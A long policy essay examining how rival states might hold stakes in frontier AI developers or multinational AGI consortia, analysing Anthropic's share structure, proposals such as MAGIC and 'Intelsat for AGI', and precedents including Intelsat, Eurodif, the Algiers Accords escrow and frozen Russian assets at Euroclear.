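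Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing. If a rival government held 20% of the Class A shares, it would have about 10% of the ordinary vote and no say over most of the board. However, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share, Lichtenberg explains that it follows the split among the Class A votes, so the rival's votes would count for about twice as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, and adds that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

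A good argument for this arrangement is that it prevents a hostile government from buying control of a frontier developer on the stock market. But it also means that a rival's shares would be a claim on income and very little else, and it does nothing to limit the host government. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so it must obey US government orders whatever its shareholders want.

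Several banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong for shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, according to *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The banks cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on trade in defence products. Underwriters had also turned away Chinese and Hong Kong orders when the rocket company SpaceX listed earlier in the year. Bostrom had listed the same arms rules among the US government's means of controlling defence contractors. In Anthropic's case, they kept these institutions from buying a stake that could later be seized.

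Investors in friendly countries had a mixed experience. *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (杨, 2026) reported before the sale that Anthropic planned to sell to individuals through brokers in much of Europe, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada. Among large investors, the allocations heavily favoured Americans. *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (中财网, 2026) reported that about 1,200 institutions applied for shares and more than half received none. Much of this was ordinary scarcity, but such an oversubscribed offering will not spread ownership across the world unless someone makes that a goal.

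Indirect ownership is easier to get. In *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, Revell (2026) expects index funds and American retirement accounts to hold Anthropic shares over time. Asian investors who doubted they could get shares turned to companies with ties to Anthropic, such as Samsung and SK Telecom, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic新股认购名额稀缺，亚洲投资者转向间接标的押注*. Chinese money may reach Anthropic by such routes. But the holdings would be small and scattered, and a government seems very unlikely to call off an attack to protect them.

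A stake large enough to matter would be very expensive. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 20% stake would have cost roughly $300 billion. China's state fund for AI investment started in 2025 with the equivalent of $8.2 billion, which would have bought about 0.5% of the company.

### When governments buy shares

The US and Chinese governments have both shown interest in owning shares in their own countries' AI companies. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in The Wire China that in June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing taking stakes in OpenAI and other major American developers before they went public. China's AI fund was reportedly finishing talks to invest in DeepSeek. Anthropic has since gone public, and none of its five classes of stock is reserved for the US government.

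Such stakes would not give either government anything to lose in the other's country. Zhang warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may hesitate to intervene against it on safety or competition grounds. That reluctance might protect the company as a whole, but the stake might also make foreign shares less safe, because the government would gain from cancelling them. If it owned 10% of the company and cancelled foreign holdings of 20%, its own stake would rise to 12.5%.

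State ownership can also tie a company more closely to its own country's technology. According to Zhang, Beijing wants DeepSeek to build its models around Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has worked with Huawei to adapt its latest models to them. When a government uses its shareholding to reduce dependence on foreigners, its companies become less entangled with those of a rival state.

Investments by Gulf states are the closest thing to foreign state ownership of an American frontier developer. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round in 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined one of Anthropic's in 2025. Investors at that stage negotiate their access to information in private contracts, and the terms are seldom public. Their votes in Anthropic are capped, because Class A shares count towards the 49.9% and Class N shares have almost no votes. These holdings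 show that American companies will accept money from foreign states. They are weak evidence about China, because neither Gulf state is competing with the United States for the lead in AI and both need American permission to buy advanced chips.

### What readers of the proposal objected to

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that its model was unfair. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction, and thought the model would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. He said governments could still tax the winners, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but he would count a tax approaching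 100% as confiscation.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. He compares this with a case where the US government owns the only AGI project and every American has an equal part of it. The figure would then be about 0.96, because nearly 96% of humanity would have no part of it.

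His answer about taxes is reasonable as domestic policy, but it should worry a foreign investor. The host could set a rate anywhere between an extra 10% and nearly 100%, and it would collect the revenue. A windfall tax of 60% would formally treat American and foreign shareholders alike, but the Americans might get some of the money back through public spending, and the host could insist that it had expropriated no one.

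Another reader worried that the builders of a superintelligence might shape it to favour themselves over everyone else, including their own shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He added that under open global investment either the company or the host government can stop a dangerous system, because both have to approve it, whereas a government-run project has only one such check. This is a real advantage for an American citizen, but a rival state would control neither veto.

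A reader raised the objection that matters most for relations between rivals, which is that the model relies on well-established property rights, while China has weaker corporate law and more interference by the ruling party. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version of open global investment would, by definition, give foreign investors reasonably reliable protection. Weak property rights therefore make that version less likely to come about, but no less desirable if it does.

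That is logically correct, but it leaves the proposal one-sided. If Americans do not trust Chinese protections, China will own American shares and Americans will own few Chinese ones. China then has little to retaliate against if Washington cancels its holdings. An exchange of shares would hold up better, at least while the two sides' companies are worth about the same. Suppose each country holds shares worth 100 in the other's companies. If each cancels the other's holdings, neither gains. But if the American companies pull ahead, so that China's holdings are worth 300 while America's are still worth 100, the United States would gain a net 200 from mutual cancellation. The protection therefore weakens as one side pulls ahead, which is when the other side needs it.

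One reader wanted to shut down frontier AI development. Bostrom agreed that his model is not for people who want to stop AGI completely, since it compares ways of developing AGI.

### Stakes that might hold better

Giving rivals **income without votes**, as Anthropic's Class N stock does for Amazon and Google, would remove one motive for excluding or expropriating them, the fear that they will influence the company. American reviewers can already restrict foreigners' voting rights and access to information in sensitive companies, so Washington would probably find non-voting stock the easiest form to allow. But the host would gain as much money from cancelling a non-voting share as from cancelling any other, and the holder would have no vote to press for dividends. A contract for a fixed percentage of revenue would be better, because the company would owe the money even if its board declared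 no dividend.

**Pooled funds** mix the rival's money with everyone else's. If a Chinese state investor holds units in a fund alongside American pensioners, the US government cannot cancel the fund's Anthropic shares without hurting the pensioners. This only partly addresses the weakness in the argument about elite investors, because the government can still order the fund's manager to freeze only the Chinese investor's account. Concealing who owns the account would make that harder, but then the investor's stake could not reassure anyone, because nobody would know whose it was.

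Pooling also weakens a government's financial incentive not to destroy an AI company. If a government has $100 billion in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in one AI company, it would directly lose at most about $2 billion by destroying that company. It would have more to lose if the fund held only frontier developers. The fund's manager usually controls the votes. Bostrom cites an estimate that three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500 index. The LessWrong reader who declined to invest in Anthropic recalled that the offer also had a manager voting on behalf of a pool of small investors.

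**Early dividends** would give the owner money before a crisis, but money already paid out no longer deters an attack. They would also use cash that the company could spend on compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz titled a section of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". A company in a race will want to spend its cash on chips, and a rival's shareholding gives it little reason to do otherwise.

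Shares that trade freely are a weaker deterrent, because a government planning to sabotage an AI company could sell its holding first and lose nothing by the attack. It could also profit by betting that the share price would fall. Nobody could sell $300 billion of stock unnoticed, so a sale that large might at least serve as a warning, but a smaller holding could be sold quietly. To deter sabotage, the shares would need a rule against selling them for several years, or a third party holding them in escrow.

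**Payment in computing time** would be the most useful kind of return for a rival that fears falling behind. Each month the shareholder would receive access to the company's latest models, or hours on its chips, instead of a dividend. The host cannot take back computing that the owner has already used, and bombing the data centre would end the payments. Companies already do the reverse and exchange computing for shares. Zhang notes in The Wire China that Alibaba has reportedly paid for some of its stakes in Chinese AI developers partly with cloud credits, which ties the developers to Alibaba's machines.

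The same tie would let the host coerce the owner, because a country that came to rely on the computing would suffer if it stopped. The host would also gain from stopping it, since it could use the chips itself. Raw computing time would let a rival owner train its own frontier models, which might cause the shift in power that the host fears. Access to finished models gives away less and is easier to monitor. Under the November rule on remote access, Washington would have to approve any large arrangement based on raw computing. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of further American restrictions on dealings with China and of Chinese retaliation.

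## Projects owned by several governments

A foreign shareholder's rights in an American AI company depend on American law. In a consortium, several governments would own and govern an AI project together. Their treaty could settle much of what the host state's law would otherwise decide, such as how many votes each government has, what it receives, and what happens if it leaves or the others expel it. Four recent proposals cover a wide range of designs, but none includes a rule for how a member leaves.

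### Who would belong

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium with a legal world monopoly on developing advanced AI. MAGIC would run a single secure facility. Its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations) and have cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. Any state could join by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China leading the way. States that stayed out, and members that broke the rules, would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

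A state that joined would learn little about the work inside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide membership conflicts with security, so they would have many states observe the ban and few take part in the most advanced research. Reviewers would vet findings before passing them even to scientists from member countries. Most members would receive finished results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. The proposal's lack of voting rules is a large gap, because a government that gives up its own AI programme to a monopoly will want to know who can outvote it.

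In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a plain-English treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium that built the first global satellite network. He presents the draft as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chipmaking. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. Other countries and large companies could buy equity later, but the companies would have no votes. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse.

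Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. A country that accepted the limit without joining would be "in good standing". It would receive some equity, restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use the resulting AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, say OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could end the race at once by sharing its model, but neither government could trust the other to share its best model rather than an inferior one. If both put their money and talent into a single laboratory that remained the best in the world, each government would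 know that it was at the frontier. OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run finished models (inference compute) roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss how the governments would make decisions. Two equal partners have no majority, so a serious disagreement could stop the project.

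*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that excludes the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. The founders would choose the voting rules. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and would probably receive licences to use the models. They would avoid relying on computers in non-member states, though the chips would still be mostly American. The plan gives neither the United States nor China anything to lose in the other's project. It would instead benefit third countries, which would be harder to coerce if they had their own frontier model.

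Projects owned by governments other than the United States and China would start far behind both in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China 231,000, and the G7 countries other than the United States 79,000. An equal split of the American and Chinese totals would have moved the equivalent of 424,000 chips to China's side. Goldstein and Salib's proposal would transfer less, because only some of those chips run finished models. But Washington's November rule on remote access would require a licence for even a small fraction of that amount.

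### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing share 10%, and later buyers can acquire the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values it may have, when to deploy it, who is in good standing, and any change to the treaty. The table assumes that countries hold all the equity and that all of it carries votes.

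| Countries voting together | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | Passes | Passes, if the other founders' consent is not needed |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
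| All non-founders | 33% | Fails | Fails, and cannot block one |

The United States can decide ordinary matters alone and block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48% of the vote. To pass a major decision, it needs about 14.7 more percentage points, which the other founders have just enough votes to supply if they all agree. An average founder has a little under 2 points, so if even one refused, the United States would probably need votes from non-founders.

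Countries outside the founding group have very little power. Even if China, India and all the others voted together, they would be a third of a percentage point short of the votes needed to block a major decision.

MacAskill's main text says that two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, must also agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this condition. The condition matters because the project would sell the last 23% of the equity in stages. If unsold equity carries no votes, only 77 points can vote at the beginning, and the United States holds 52 of them, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, that would be enough for it to choose the developer and set the limits on the AI's values without any other founder's support. Equity bought by companies would have a similar effect if the treaty leaves it out of the count. If companies ended up with 22 of the 23 points, the United States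 would keep two-thirds of the votes permanently.

If China were invited but did not join, and still stopped training frontier models, it would receive a little under 1% of the equity under the formula for countries in good standing, which divides half of their allocation equally and half by population. It could buy more, but even the whole 23% would not give it a veto unless a founder took its side. It would also lack the off-switches and pieces of encrypted model weights that MacAskill reserves for founders as protection against an American takeover. Having given up its own frontier training, China could not block a later vote by the founders to declare it no longer in good standing and cut it off.

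MacAskill defends the 52% by arguing that the United States dominates AI anyway and would not join on worse terms. This is a good argument for Britain or Japan, since the likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes. It is much weaker for China, which has its own frontier developers. MacAskill concedes that a project like his is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

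### What the original Intelsat shows about rivals

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the satellites. Each country's votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States about 60%. New members together could receive no more than 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

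The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 points in addition to the American votes, which required at least some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

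American control did not last. The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, and these took effect in 1973. Comsat lost management of the system after a transition, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Under the new treaty, published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), all but three of the board's governors could also pass a measure however few votes they held, so the United States could no longer block one without the support of at least three other governors.

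Washington accepted this because it expected its technical lead to shrink and cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite. Forethought points out that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might be less willing to make that trade. MacAskill's treaty is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI is a bad time for the weaker members to renegotiate, because the leader may no longer need anything from them.

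The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. According to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), it would have had 0.5% of the votes if it had accepted an invitation to join in 1964. Moscow also objected to the goal of a single global system and to a membership rule that kept out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China. In November 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight other communist countries, each with one vote. But only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets, so the CIA expected it to make the important decisions despite the equal votes.

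Intelsat is mostly evidence about how allies share a project. The Europeans accepted a minority position because they could not build a rival system. Members could also keep their most sensitive communications out of it, since the treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security. An AGI project would have no such boundary between civilian and security uses, because the same model could design a drug or plan a cyberattack.

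Rival states cooperated in limited ways. The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect and more than a year before the United States recognised the Beijing government. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to upgrade their crisis hotline by running it over both Intelsat and Soviet satellites, with each country building a ground station for the other's system. Both countries joined Inmarsat, a satellite service for ships, in early 1979, as the United Nations Treaty Series records. Inmarsat's rules normally capped any member's votes at 25%. In 1985 Intelsat officials discussed membership with the Soviet Union on terms that included no automatic access to technology and no quota of staff posts, but according to *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat*, from a 1989 report for the US Congress, the Soviet Union had settled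 for being a customer.

These cases suggest that rivals will share a useful service if neither can dominate it, or if each keeps its own system. No superpower in these cases gave up its own programme for a small vote in a project led by its rival. The closest parallel to MacAskill's invitation to China is the invitation Moscow turned down in 1964.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif shows what can happen to a partner after a political break. In the 1970s, Iran bought into this French-based consortium, which enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes an old report that Sofidif, a French-Iranian company, owned 25% of Eurodif and that Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, giving Iran an indirect share of 10%. Iran also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission and Eurodif in 1974.

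After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power and repudiated the contracts. It wanted its loan repaid with interest, while the French side wanted compensation for cancelled orders. Eurodif and Sofidif tried to freeze the money that France owed Iran. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, a French case decided in April 1982, dealt with whether Iran's sovereign immunity protected that money. The two governments later agreed on international arbitration and a partial repayment of $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*, and Iran's parliament ratified the deal in May 1987.

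France and Iran reached a final settlement only at the end of 1991. The Arms Control Association puts Iran's total reimbursement at $1.6 billion. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this money bought considerably less than the original loan would have in 1974. Iran kept its shares, and Lowry's *French links Iran's nuclear project* reports that it was still appointing a representative to Sofidif in 2012. But the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to it.

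Iran cancelled first, so it would be unfair to say that the host simply cheated its partner. Iran kept its shares and its claim to dividends, and it eventually got its money back, but it lost the uranium. A government that joins an AI consortium mainly to have the models could end up in the same position, receiving dividends but with no models to run. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

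### Why CERN dropped Russia and ITER kept it

Abecassis and colleagues mention CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent for their partnership. Russia was an observer at CERN but never a full member, and hundreds of scientists from its institutes worked on experiments there. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member states suspended its observer status in March 2022 and let its cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow, and some physicists based in Russia continued their work under that agreement.

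The member states were responding to a war, not to a breach of the laboratory's scientific rules, and Russia had no vote. A partner in an AI consortium could likewise lose its place over something unrelated to AI, such as a blockade of Taiwan, and it would know this when deciding how much of its own programme to give up. The surviving link through Dubna is mildly encouraging, since it kept some contact going when direct ties had become politically impossible. Such a link would be less useful for AI, because particle physicists publish most of what they find, while a frontier developer would want to close this kind of indirect channel.

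ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, kept working with Russia after 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation. ITER's members, which include the United States, China and Russia, contribute mostly components rather than cash, and Russia went on delivering parts. Russia's full membership probably helped, but so did the other members' need for those parts. CERN could run its collider without Russia, whereas replacing Russian components would have delayed a reactor that was already late. A government worried about expulsion should therefore prefer to contribute something the others cannot easily buy elsewhere, although it could also use that contribution to blackmail them.

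### Leaving, expelling and settling disputes

A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as it gave notice but still had to pay its share of existing commitments. The assembly, where each state had one vote, could expel a member that broke the treaty. Most legal disputes that members could not settle in a reasonable time went to arbitration. Under Inmarsat's *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*, any party to a dispute could normally demand arbitration after a year, and members that had left were still bound by the result.

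These rules worked for satellites partly because a departing member could not take the satellites with it. An AI consortium has to decide whether a departing member keeps the model. If every member has a copy of the weights, a member loses little by leaving, but if a departing member gets nothing, the others may be tempted to drive it out. A reasonable compromise would let the member keep the latest model the consortium has released to everyone, but nothing still in training. Losing access to future models should be enough to make a member hesitate to leave.

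The consortium also needs a rule for an expelled member's equity and computing time. To avoid rewarding false accusations, it could leave both unused, or sell the equity and pay the expelled member.

MacAskill leaves it to a two-thirds vote to decide whether a member has broken the rules. The founders can win that vote together, so the United States and its allies would decide the case if China were accused. A panel with arbitrators from both sides and a neutral chair would be fairer, but arbitration could take a year, which is far too long in a crisis. The treaty should therefore require that every member keeps receiving models and computing time until the panel decides. The host state could still cut members off, but everyone would then know that it had broken the agreement.

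A project with two equal partners also needs a rule for what happens when they disagree. Suppose OpenSeek's governments cannot agree on whether to start a large training run. If the run must wait for agreement, the country that is behind can block it to win trade concessions, but if it can go ahead without agreement, the country that controls the chips can ignore its partner. Intelsat's 60-day rule partly solves this problem, because it lowered the number of votes needed without letting the strongest member act alone. However, the rule depended on having other members to provide the votes. In a project shared by Washington and Beijing, a third group of countries with a few votes could do this if both governments trusted it.

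### Can rivals share a laboratory and keep its secrets?

A common objection to all these projects is that staff from several countries will leak what they know. MacAskill lists weaker information security among the disadvantages of involving more governments. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, monitoring of employees' private lives, and separate teams that do not know each other's work. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose 130,000 workers kept its nature secret from the public until the end of the war. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Export controls can also obstruct joint projects, even among allies. American arms rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes.

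Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between rivals can be useful. When engineers from competing companies swap ideas at a Silicon Valley party, their employers lose an advantage. But if the United States and China want neither country to pull ahead, leaks between their researchers help keep them level, and the shared ideas speed up the whole laboratory.

This largely resolves the worry about secrets passing between the partners, provided both have really accepted parity. It does nothing to prevent leaks to criminals or other states, and a larger staff from two countries gives spies more people to recruit. A government that is clearly ahead may also see parity as a loss.

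Leaks could also help a secret national laboratory, which is the larger difficulty. It could learn everything OpenSeek knew and add its own discoveries without sharing them. If the laboratory had enough chips, OpenSeek would no longer be the best in the world, and the argument for OpenSeek would no longer hold. Goldstein and Salib want both governments to channel their AI investment into the joint project, which would leave less for a secret one, but they do not explain how either government would check that the other had done so. MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI" address the problem more directly by banning large training runs elsewhere, but they too depend on inspectors being able to find the chips.

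Joint staff might do some of that checking. Only a limited number of people can lead frontier research, so colleagues would notice if several of the best Chinese or American researchers suddenly went home. A government could keep a secret team separate from the start, but then it would have to leave some of its strongest people out of OpenSeek, and the other side might ask where they were.

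## Escrow accounts and neutral custodians

A treaty can promise that an accused member will keep its models and computing time until a panel rules, but the state that hosts the chips can ignore the treaty. Another approach is to put something valuable where neither rival can take it. In an escrow, a third party called the custodian holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. House buyers use escrow routinely, and companies that rely on a supplier's software sometimes have a custodian keep the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

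Rival governments could use a custodian in two ways. A government could deposit something it would forfeit if it broke a promise, such as a promise not to attack the other side's data centres. Or the custodian could hold what one side owes the other, so that neither has to deliver first and trust the other to follow.

### Money, shares, weights and chips

| Asset | What release means | How someone could get round the custodian |
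|---|---|---|
| Money or gold | The custodian returns the deposit or pays it to the other side | A government blocks payments in its own currency or leans on the bank's government |
| Share certificates | The owner may sell and vote again, or the shares pass to the other side | The company's host state freezes the shares |
| Model weights | The recipient gets remote use of the model, or a copy of the file | The depositor keeps its own copy and trains a better model |
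| Chips or computing time | The depositor regains full control of the chips, or loses them | The country where they stand seizes them, or the supplier withholds parts |

Money is the easiest of these to hold, but a custodian that keeps dollars needs access to American banks, and the US government can cut off that access.

Holding share certificates in escrow can stop the owner from selling them before an attack, but it cannot protect the owner from the host state. If a custodian in Geneva held certificates for a tenth of Anthropic, the US government could still order the company to withhold the dividends.

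*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to release the weights of a model that allied countries would train together. The project could let users access the model remotely, or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. It could later end remote access, but it could not recall weights it had transferred.

### When a deposit restrains its owner

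The argument for escrow between rivals has three premises.

1. The custodian is outside both sides' reach, so neither can order it to hand over the asset.
2. Both sides can check whether the conditions for release have been satisfied.
3. Neither side can credibly threaten the custodian.

If all three hold, a government that makes a deposit can expect to lose it by breaking its promise and to keep it otherwise. Both expectations matter. Let D be the value of the deposit, f the chance that the government loses it after an attack, and w the chance that it loses it even if it behaves well. With A again standing for what the government would gain from attacking and C for its other costs, it holds back when

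C + (f − w)·D > A.

Suppose a government would gain 100 from an attack, lose 40 from it in other ways, and has a deposit of 120 with a custodian. If the custodian is 90% likely to confiscate the deposit after an attack and 5% likely to confiscate it without one, attacking adds an expected loss of 0.85 × 120 + 40 = 142. This exceeds the gain, so the government holds back. If the government thinks it has an even chance of losing the deposit without attacking, the added loss falls to 0.4 × 120 + 40 = 88, and it attacks. A custodian that always confiscates therefore deters no better than one that never does, because in both cases attacking doesn't change the government's chance of losing its deposit.

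Unlike an ordinary stake, a deposit also deters an attack just as strongly when the AI project has backups, because a custodian can take all of it no matter how little the bombs destroy.

### How the Algiers Accords worked

The Algiers Accords of 1981 are a good example of escrow working between enemies. Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. Each side then held something the other wanted, and neither would hand it over first. Algeria acted as intermediary and published the terms on 19 January 1981 in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The two governments accepted them separately. The exchange went as follows.

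1. The United States moved Iranian assets worth $7.955 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. They included 1.63 million ounces of gold, which the parties valued at about $940 million.
2. Once Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, Iran had to let its 52 American hostages leave immediately.
3. The hostages flew out on 20 January, and Algeria's government certified that they had left safely.
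4. The certificate triggered the release of the money. About $3.67 billion went to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks, $1.42 billion stayed in escrow for other and disputed debts, and the remaining $2.87 billion or so went to Iran.
5. In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.04 billion, which had been in American banks at home, to a Dutch settlement bank. Half of the transfers, up to $1 billion, went into a security account to pay American claims against Iran, and Iran received the rest.
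6. A tribunal in The Hague decided the claims. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three.

Both sides kept their commitments partly because the trigger was simple. A diplomat can check at an airport whether 52 people have left a country, so Algeria did not have to judge anyone's intentions.

The withdrawal rules also helped. Either government could withdraw before Algeria issued its certificate, but only on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice, Iran could free the hostages within the 72 hours and still collect the money. If Iran gave notice, the money went back to the United States. Neither could gain by cheating at the last moment, and once the hostages had left, the United States could not stop the payment.

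The arrangement also divided responsibility between Algeria, which decided whether Iran had met its obligations, and a British bank, which held the assets. Iran probably trusted Algeria more than Britain, while the United States probably trusted Britain more, so each had some reason to trust part of the arrangement. American banks also had an interest in it, because about 64% of the first transfer went towards debts or stayed in reserve for them.

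The security account came under more strain. Under the Dutch text in the Netherlands' treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), its sole purpose was to secure and pay the tribunal's awards. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and it did so for many years. But on 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance dropped to about $254 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. The United States brought a claim in September 1993.

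The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal took more than seven years to decide the case. In *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), it found that Iran had been in breach of its duty to replenish the account since 1992, but it declined to order payment because it expected Iran to comply. Iran had argued that the account had paid every award so far and that the only two private claims left were worth at most $62 million before interest. The custodian could pay out what it already held without anyone's cooperation, but it could not make Iran add more.

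### Custodians that obeyed someone else

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel bank for central banks, had better legal protection than most custodians. Its *Introductory Note on the Bank for International Settlements 1930–1945* (1997) describes the special immunities it received under an international agreement of January 1930. The BIS's founding shareholders included the central banks of Germany, Britain and France. Czechoslovakia, fearing Germany, deposited gold worth £5.6 million with the BIS, according to *The Bank of England's dirty secret*. The gold was in London, in the BIS's account at the Bank of England.

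In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak National Bank told the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel to transfer gold to an account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS did so, and says it later learned that the Czechoslovak officials had acted under duress. The British government had meanwhile moved to block Czech assets, but the transfer still went through, as the historian David Blaazer notes (quoted in BullionVault, 2018). The block may have missed the gold because the account holding it was in the BIS's name.

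Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tons of gold in 1939 and 1940, including gold that Germany took by other routes. Michalek reports in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* that a post-war commission recognised the country's claim to a share of the recovered gold, but that the country did not physically receive its share until 1982.

The Basel bank's immunity did not help, because Germany controlled the depositor and did not need to coerce the custodian. An AI company could be in a similar position if its government ordered it to recall weights or chips from escrow. A custodian should therefore not release an asset on its owner's word alone. The Algiers terms had such a protection, since neither government could obtain the money immediately just by asking.

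After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for financial institutions around the world, obeyed European Union sanctions that barred it from returning the Russian central bank's assets. Its *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) calls applying sanctions "a key obligation", and as a Belgian company Euroclear had little choice. According to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), it held €204 billion in frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, out of a balance sheet of €244 billion. By then the European Commission had received about €8 billion from their reinvestment.

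Russia has not lost its legal claim to the principal of its assets frozen at Euroclear. European leaders considered using the funds for Ukraine, but Belgium's prime minister objected and they chose a joint loan of €90 billion instead, according to Belga News Agency's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026) reported that Euroclear's chief executive warned in November 2026 that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company. Custody thus gave Russia some protection against confiscation but did not prevent it from losing the use of its money.

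The third premise also failed. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Holding the assets in a traditionally neutral country might not have helped, because Switzerland also adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022.

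One party can impose custody on another, as the United States did with Afghanistan's reserves. When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, American financial institutions held about $7 billion belonging to its central bank. The United States froze the money and in 2022 put half of it into the Fund for the Afghan People, a Geneva-based foundation that banks with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Dawn quotes the BIS as saying it only carries out the trustees' instructions. The Afghan central bank, by then under Taliban control, objected to any use of the reserves for unrelated purposes.

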